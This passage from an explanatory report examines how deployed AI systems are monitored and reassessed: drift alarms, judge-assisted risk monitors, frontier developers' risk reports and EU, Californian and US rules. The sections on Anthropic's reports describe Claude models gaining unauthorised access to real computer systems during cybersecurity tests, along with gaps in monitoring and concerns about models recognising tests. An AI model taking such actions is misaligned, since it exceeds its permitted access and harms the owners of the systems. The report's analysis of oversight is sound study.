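A change in inputs doesn't necessarily change the risk, because the system may handle the new inputs just as well. If more of the retailer's customers began writing in Spanish and the agent handled their messages as well as before, an input monitor would raise an alarm even though the failure rate hadn't changed. Drift can even reduce risk. The invented agent is worse at spotting false claims about subscriptions than about parcels, so its failure rate would fall if fewer people made subscription claims.

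A system's performance can change even when its inputs don't drift. The supplier might replace the model, or a new law might extend the deadline for returns and so change the right answer. A monitor that tracks only inputs would show nothing unusual in either case.

Podkopaev and Ramdas used images to show the difference between visible changes and harmful ones. They trained a small network to read clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and tested whether its error rate had risen by 10%. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently set off the alarm. Moving the digit within the image did, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion. In a second experiment, they added three strengths of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently did enough harm to set off the alarm. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would have raised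 many unnecessary alarms.

### When labels are scarce

Staff can't check every conversation, but an automated judge can. Its labels are cheap and partly wrong. Prediction-powered inference, a method published in 2023, combines the two kinds of label by using the judge on a large sample and correcting it with a small one:

estimated failure rate = judge's rate on the unreviewed conversations + (staff's rate − judge's rate) on the reviewed ones

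Suppose the judge flags 1.5% of the 6,500 conversations that the retailer's staff don't review in a week. Among the 500 that they do review, the judge flags 8, or 1.6%, while the staff find 5 failures, or 1%. The judge's rate is therefore 0.6 points too high on the reviewed conversations, and subtracting that from 1.5% gives a corrected estimate of 0.9%. The correction removes the judge's average error even if nobody knows what causes it. If the judge usually agrees with the staff, the estimate is also more precise than one based on the staff's 500 labels alone.

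*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate in the alarm that Podkopaev and Ramdas designed for true labels only. The method also weights the judge's labels by how well its past labels matched the true ones. A judge whose labels were unrelated to the true ones would get almost no weight, and the monitor would rely on the human labels.

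They describe the limit on false alarms as assumption-free, which is true of the judge's accuracy and of how the data shift over time. But the method still has requirements:

- Some true labels have to arrive at every time step.
- The loss has to lie between 0 and 1.
- The cases that people label have to be a random sample of the same traffic as the rest.

The last requirement rules out using only the conversations that screening software flagged as suspicious, because the judge's errors on those may differ from its errors elsewhere. The human labels also have to be right. If reviewers accept the agent's explanation whenever it sounds plausible, the method will adjust the judge's results towards the reviewers' mistakes.

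In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, and the true average loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only true labels. A monitor with no true labels never raised the alarm during the experiment.

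The next experiment used a small language model answering questions, with harder questions introduced from step 200. The loss passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. A better judge brought the average alarm forward, from step 509 with a small open model to step 450 with GPT-4.1.

These improvements are real but modest. The delay fell by about a fifth in the image test and by about an eighth in the main language test. Even with the judge's help, the monitor needed 220 more true labels after the loss had passed the tolerated level. Most experiments also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have made the delays longer. An operator that can label more cases would probably gain more from doing so than from a better formula, but when labels are expensive,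 the method makes good use of a small number of them.

### Estimating where the risk comes from

From an alarm, the retailer learns that wrongful payments have increased, but not whether the cause is the supplier's model, the courier's records or a new trick. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that would also estimate the cause. It would observe only an AI system's inputs and outputs, and keep a running probabilistic estimate of the risk from the system's datasets, its hardware and its models or algorithms.

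The monitor predicts the system's next action, measures how unlikely the actual action was under that prediction, and updates its estimate of how likely each source is to explain the difference. It models the three risks as hidden quantities that change slowly, and separates them from the fast changes of ordinary interaction. If the estimated risk from one source exceeds its budget, the monitor can restrict that source, for example by limiting the use of a dataset.

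Banerjee and Raju proved mathematical results and worked through one example with assumed numbers, but they did not test the monitor on a running system. In the example, an assistant for doctors is asked about combining two medicines. It answers confidently, without citing a source, that the patient needs no special monitoring. The monitor had given a confident, uncited answer a 4% probability, so the answer's surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.2. This exceeds the assumed threshold of 2.5, so the monitor flags the answer. It then rates the risk from the dataset at 0.977, far above the budget of 0.3, and the other two risks below 0.04. These ratings follow from probabilities chosen for the example, so it shows how the calculation works but not whether the monitor would find the right cause.

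The example also has the problem of repeated looks. Even if the assistant kept behaving exactly as predicted, 4% of its answers to such questions would exceed the surprise threshold and be flagged. The paper treats each flag as a prompt for further investigation, and a busy service would produce many.

The theorem on false alarms bounds the long-run share of checks in which a risk rating exceeds its threshold by mistake, assuming that the estimates follow a stable bell curve while nothing is wrong. If the threshold were three standard deviations above the normal level, that share would be about 0.13%. A monitor that checked an agent after each of 1,000 daily requests would still produce more than one false reading a day on average.

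A more serious limitation of the theorem on detection delay is that it assumes the monitor already knows how the hidden risk's behaviour has changed and uses the correct new value from the moment the change begins. A real monitor would have to work that out from the data, which is the hard part of detecting a change. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are restrictive for arbitrary real-world shifts.

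In some cases, it may also be impossible to infer a cause from behaviour alone. If the refund agent began paying more claims about lost parcels, a faulty model and a reworded courier record could produce exactly the same conversations. Banerjee and Raju accept this limit and suggest training the monitor on past cases with known causes. They also sensibly propose testing it by degrading one component at a time and checking whether the matching risk rating rises while the others stay the same. The retailer could run a similar test without the new framework by repeating its scripted requests with the old courier wording and then with the new.

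## How do frontier AI developers use periodic reports and monitoring?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, worry most about harms that have never happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They test a model's capabilities, monitor its behavior, and argue in writing for their estimate of the risk, because they can't count such harms in a weekly sample the way the hypothetical retailer counts wrongful refunds. Their reports deal with catastrophes, so the retailer would learn nothing about refunds from its supplier's report.

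### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, required tests every three months. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late in 2024. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

The first version of Anthropic's policy also called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin between the tested model and a dangerous capability, measured by how much further the company could scale up its models. Anthropic admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The next version of the policy asked only for informal estimates.

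Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Each report describes the safety of Anthropic's models "at the time of publication". It covers every publicly deployed model and some that only staff can use, unlike a system card, which accompanies a new model. Anthropic has to estimate how much risk each threat poses after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. It also has to review changes to its safeguards since the previous report and decisions to start using models internally.

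Since July, Anthropic's reports have had to be complete only up to a coverage date, which can be 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that it could write more thorough reports without adding last-minute developments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the second report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after that coverage date. The blogger thezvi comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like quite a while.

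The lag adds to the interval between reports. If Anthropic takes the full six months to publish its next Risk Report, a model released on 16 July might not appear in one until 14 February 2027, seven months later.

### Events that require an earlier update

Two events require Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model between reports:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
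- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgement, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination, so the public waits longer if the company is slow to decide.

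Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is an analysis of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. It appeared on 7 April, between the two Risk Reports. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that red-teamers had tested only one key component of its monitoring system.

A lapse in a safeguard is not one of the triggers. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as a Risk Report describes them or to disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. According to The Next Web, the August report disclosed that the filters against bioweapons requests had not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Eleven months is nearly twice the longest interval the policy allows between reports. A daily automated check that the filters were on would suit this kind of fault much better than a report published two to four times a year.

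Anthropic can also act without a trigger. Since April, its policy has explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

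### Evidence in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, in eight claims. The first two are that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. To support the third claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its work on deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and an alignment assessment.

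Monitoring matters most in the later claims, which concern what would happen if a model misbehaved. Anthropic uses software to review records of internal use after the fact, and evaluates how well the software works. It also tries to stop some actions before they take effect, using isolated computing environments, code review and classifiers. It considers these measures "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive.

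Anthropic lists several ways the assessment could be wrong. Its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and dangerous abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. A sudden change would be a particular problem for a report that has to stay accurate for several months.

Between February and August, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, according to an article on the website of the broker Webull. Its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models, so running them more often would not help.

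Anthropic connected its "increased uncertainty" with incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three cases, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by searching old transcripts, not from the models' test scores.

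Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which a model had also had internet access. After finding those transcripts in August, it identified a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

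The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about it when it published its first Risk Report, which assessed Opus 4.6. The relevant transcript already existed, but nobody had looked at it. Outside tests of companies' monitoring, including one at Anthropic described in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), have also found gaps.

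### Who checks the reports

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. This means either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

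Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. According to thezvi, it had not requested a review of the August report. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. In the full procedure, Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

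METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR wrote a second version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In May, METR recommended that readers use the original review, because it addressed the report as METR had first received it.

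METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report on different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not request any redactions. For the section on automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

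This second review is more useful to a sceptical reader because METR could check the claims against other evidence. But it came out on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the report and just over 16 weeks after the coverage date. If Anthropic had published its next report three months after this one, the review would have come out nine days before it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, assesses the February rewrite. It appears on the website of the research organisation GovAI but gives their own views. They were initially rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. They later viewed the new policy more favourably. The old commitment had an escape clause, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under it. They also value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining the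 company's decisions.

They are concerned that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they compare to grading its own homework. They suggest that Anthropic could help outside reviewers get established by committing to work with them. The Trust's new power and METR's reviews partly address this concern. However, Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", which gives it considerable influence over whether a review is compulsory.

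### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind relies on the margin between its alert thresholds and its critical capability levels to cover the time between rounds of tests, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its early warning evaluations work as intended, a model triggers an alert before it or a successor can reach the critical level.

Suppose the critical level is completing 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and the company sets the alert at 60%. If models improve by 10 percentage points between rounds of testing, a model that scores 59% today will be followed by one that scores 69%, which triggers the alert before the critical level is reached. If they improve by 25 points, the next model will score 84%, and the first alert will come after the critical level has been passed. The company therefore needs a forecast of progress, as well as the test, to set the alert threshold.

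The usefulness of an alert also depends on the response to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that Google DeepMind's framework often left the response open, for example by listing safeguards that it "may include" once a model reached a critical level for misuse. Google DeepMind called its levels for misalignment exploratory and did not say how much misalignment risk would be acceptable. However, its framework was one of only two out of twelve to score above 10% for tracking changes in risk that come from outside the model. The company said it would consider "model independent information", including its own progress in speeding up machine learning research.

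### OpenAI's assessments and monitoring

OpenAI assesses its models before release against capability levels it calls High and Critical. According to Stelling and colleagues, its 2025 framework was unusual in defining some of these levels numerically. One threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, was a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at critical thresholds if its safeguards were not ready, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Outsiders also contribute evidence, as when METR published its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI deployed the model.

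OpenAI's assessments cover monitoring. Its framework set three aims for safeguards against misuse: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and restricting some capabilities to trusted users. A judgement before release that a model is safe enough can therefore depend on monitoring that starts only after release.

Monitoring can also start before release. Internal checks, such as the layers OpenAI lists in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, can reveal misbehaviour before anyone has written a release assessment. If these checks also cover tests, they can catch harm during the assessment itself, such as the unauthorised access in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The usual sequence of testing first and monitoring later no longer works if a model under test can already affect the outside world.

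### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with more credit for firm promises than for phrases like "we may consider". They weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance of the process. One researcher did the initial scoring in each area, and two others reviewed all the scores.

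Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the twelve companies' best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Companies' scores for how often they promise to test their models were sharply divided. Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company to specify both a time interval and an amount of additional computing. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less because they did not commit to a regular schedule.

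Anthropic's perfect score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. Version 2.2 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Version 3.4 keeps a time limit for Risk Reports, but its other triggers use the word "significantly" instead of a number. The score may therefore not apply to the current policy.

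A testing schedule also needs a safety buffer, since a model can become dangerous between tests. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include this buffer because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described plans for protecting against loss of control, they left unclear whether those protections had to be in place some margin before a model reached a critical capability. Commitments on monitoring were also weak, with nine of the twelve companies scoring 10% or less for monitoring deployed models for new kinds of risk.

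The scores measure companies' written commitments, not how well their processes work. A promise to test every three months earns credit even if the tests are poor, and Anthropic's experience suggests that short intervals can make tests worse. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Companies don't always keep their written promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

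## What do laws and regulators require?

Companies can rewrite their own policies on when to test and report, as Anthropic did in February. Laws and official guidance impose some similar duties, but each covers only certain systems or organisations. None of the rules below would require the invented retailer to assess its refund agent. Refunds are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the US rules cover frontier AI developers, medical devices, banks and federal agencies. If the retailer had customers in the EU, they would have to be told that they were dealing with an AI system. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

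### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. These systems either serve listed purposes in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

A provider must manage risk for as long as the system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 9* page calls this a "continuous iterative process" with regular review. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, take account of what monitoring reveals after the sale, and adopt measures in response. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has already defined.

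The invented retailer's limit of 0.5%, set before anyone ran a test, is a threshold of this kind. But Article 9 contains no numbers and leaves open whether the provider should compare the threshold with the observed failure rate or with its upper confidence bound. A provider with no failures in 200 independent runs would pass by the first method but fail by the second, because the upper bound would be 1.5%.

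Before it is sold, the system must also go through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most systems with listed purposes carry out this check themselves. But for biometric systems, an outside body must take part in some cases, such as when the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards.

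After the sale, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still complies, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The provider follows a written monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation, and where relevant must examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. Article 72 sets no minimum frequency for monitoring and requires only that it be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

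It also doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. A provider can use data from its customers, but an employer that rejects an applicant on a system's advice rarely finds out whether that person would have done the job well.

### When a change makes a system new

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", even if the current customer keeps using it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series.

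The paper's main example involves another fictional retailer, which buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff later use the system to judge employees for promotion, feed it attendance and performance data, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification. CERRE also describes four less obvious cases:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
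- It retrains the system on the latest 12 months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

Whether a change requires a new assessment depends partly on what the first one covered. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment means fewer later changes require a new one. But a broad assessment is only as good as its tests, and a provider that writes "all future versions of the model" into its documentation has no evidence about those versions.

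For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes in advance. The recital requires a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, while the definition refers to changes that do affect it. The difference matters when a supplier replaces a model, because the new model may affect compliance, but nobody knows whether it does until somebody tests it.

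A new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect, according to the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites. Srivastava's register of evidence works on the same principle. If an organisation other than the original provider makes the modification, that organisation becomes the provider and takes over the duty to assess the system.

The rule is hardest to apply when several systems depend on one another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second sets its alert threshold for each patient according to the first one's rating. The first system's provider then recalibrates it on data from more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the ratings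 now mean something slightly different, so the second system may miss patients it would have caught before. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but the risk to patients has changed. Article 72's duty to examine interactions between systems might reveal the problem, but only after it had begun.

The European Commission is preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial change. CERRE suggests including lists of changes that do and don't qualify, as existing guidance on medical devices does, and performance thresholds where feasible. The guidelines would also need to cover changes to prompts, tools, filters and human oversight, as well as to the model.

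### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for systems with listed purposes were due to start.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's signed *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves that start date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October, accordingly shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

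The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 9. Articles 43 and 72 are in other parts, whose general start date is still 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed. Article 72 also obliges providers to monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. In practice, neither article is likely to require much of providers before December 2027.

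The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for providers' monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026.

Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that sold its first CV-screening system on 1 December 2027 could sell identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

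The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes, including some that would make a system safer. It also continues to apply if a system's risk rises while its design stays the same. For example, a hiring system would remain exempt if the mix of job applicants shifted and it began to misjudge more of them.

Once the rules apply, they should make a supplier's changes somewhat easier to track. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could oblige the supplier to tell the provider about new weights before deploying them, although the Act doesn't explicitly require this.

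### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the amendments did not postpone them. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations falls into this category. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

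The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done so. When a signatory releases a model with systemic risk, it gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, the risk assessment and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. The Code's examples include:

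- a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training or new tools;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- developments which suggest that the earlier tests or the risk assessment were materially wrong.

A developer whose own change to the model triggers an update must finish the update before releasing the change. A lapse in a safeguard could also meet the general test if the case for the model's safety relied on that safeguard. Such a lapse is not a trigger under Anthropic's policy.

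The Code also requires a signatory to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will be on the market within a month. The exemption for unchanged models weakens this requirement, because people can find new ways to misuse a model even if its weights stay the same.

Signatories therefore depend on monitoring to know when an update is due. The Code requires them to gather information after release, and suggests sources such as user feedback and rewards for people who report faults. It also requires them to assign responsibility for the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study focuses on how to divide these roles, on the grounds that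 this is where clarification is most needed.

The Code requires outside scrutiny more often than Anthropic's policy does. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that signatories must ensure that qualified, independent evaluators test their models. Exceptions include models that are at least as safe as one already assessed. Charnock and colleagues also cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it.

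### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

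A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In it, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not set a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A company that promised in its framework to repeat its tests every six months would therefore have to do so, but it could change the promise if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company sets its own trigger for a new report, as with Anthropic's Risk Reports, but here the framework has to explain how the company decides that a modification is substantial enough to require one.

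SB 53 also covers models that only a developer's own staff can use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The public does not automatically see these summaries, so they can't replace published reports.

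Between summaries, the law relies on incident reports. A developer has 15 days to tell the office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system during a test.

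### Planned changes to medical devices

US medical device law deals most directly with systems that their makers expect to update. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that wants to retrain its software every few months could therefore have to submit a new application each time.

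Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again. In guidance on AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version, including the criteria the version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

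The FDA therefore approves a test in advance, along with the range of changes the test covers. A similar plan for the invented refund agent might let the retailer adopt any new version of its supplier's model if the agent made no wrongful payments in 598 new cases, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.5%.

The plan would also need to limit retries. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing this test by luck. If the retailer tested ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%.

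The normal rules apply to any change outside the plan and to any new version that fails its tests. The plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes, so a change in a hospital's mix of patients would not trigger a test unless the plan included monitoring for it. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices, usually within 30 days of learning about them, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never produce an event that anyone recognises as reportable.

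The EU's exemption for predetermined changes resembles these plans, but differs mainly in who checks them. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. For most systems on the EU's list of high-risk purposes, the provider that writes the plan also carries out the conformity assessment.

### US banks and federal agencies

US banks have checked their mathematical models under official guidance for much longer. In SR 11-7, the main guidance from 2011 onward, regulators asked banks to review each model at least once a year. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

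Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first use, evaluating whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. If a business need is too urgent to wait for validation, the bank should tell those affected about the model's limits and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The bank then monitors whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. It should also compare the model's outputs with what happened. If they differ meaningfully, it considers whether to adjust or rebuild the model.

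The guidance no longer calls for an annual review. How often a bank validates and monitors a model now depends on the model, the available data and how much the bank relies on the model. This lets banks fit the interval to the risk, but it removes a regular check that could catch changes nobody had noticed. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

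A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. If a bank used the hypothetical refund agent, the guidance wouldn't cover it, but would cover a conventional statistical model that scored the same payments for fraud. The exclusion avoids applying rules designed for numerical estimates to systems that write text and take actions, but it also leaves out the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict from a single test.

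Federal agencies must follow stricter rules for their own use of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a public benefit. National security systems are exempt.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that resemble real use and write an impact assessment. The assessment must include a schedule for reassessment, an independent review and a formal acceptance of the risk, which resembles the "Authorize" step in federal computer security. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system for worse performance, harmful effects, and changes in the system, its data or how people use it.

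Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. An agency that has not done so must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer has granted a waiver. M-25-21 requires "periodic" human review but does not set an interval. The memorandum it replaced called for a review at least once a year and after significant modifications.

The table summarises the position in December 2026.

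| Regime | Before use | Afterwards | What prompts a new assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, tests and conformity assessment | Monitoring under a written plan | Substantial modification | Main duties postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Risk assessment and Model Report | Monitoring and incident reports | Material change or incident; usually six months for the most capable models | Voluntary code; underlying law in force |
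| California's SB 53 | Transparency report | Incident reports; summaries on internal use, by default every three months | New or substantially modified model | In force |
| US medical devices | FDA review, with an optional change plan | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Significant change outside the approved plan | In force |
| US bank guidance | Validation, with exceptions | Monitoring and comparison with outcomes | Bank's judgement, for example after poor performance or a new use | Current but not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI |
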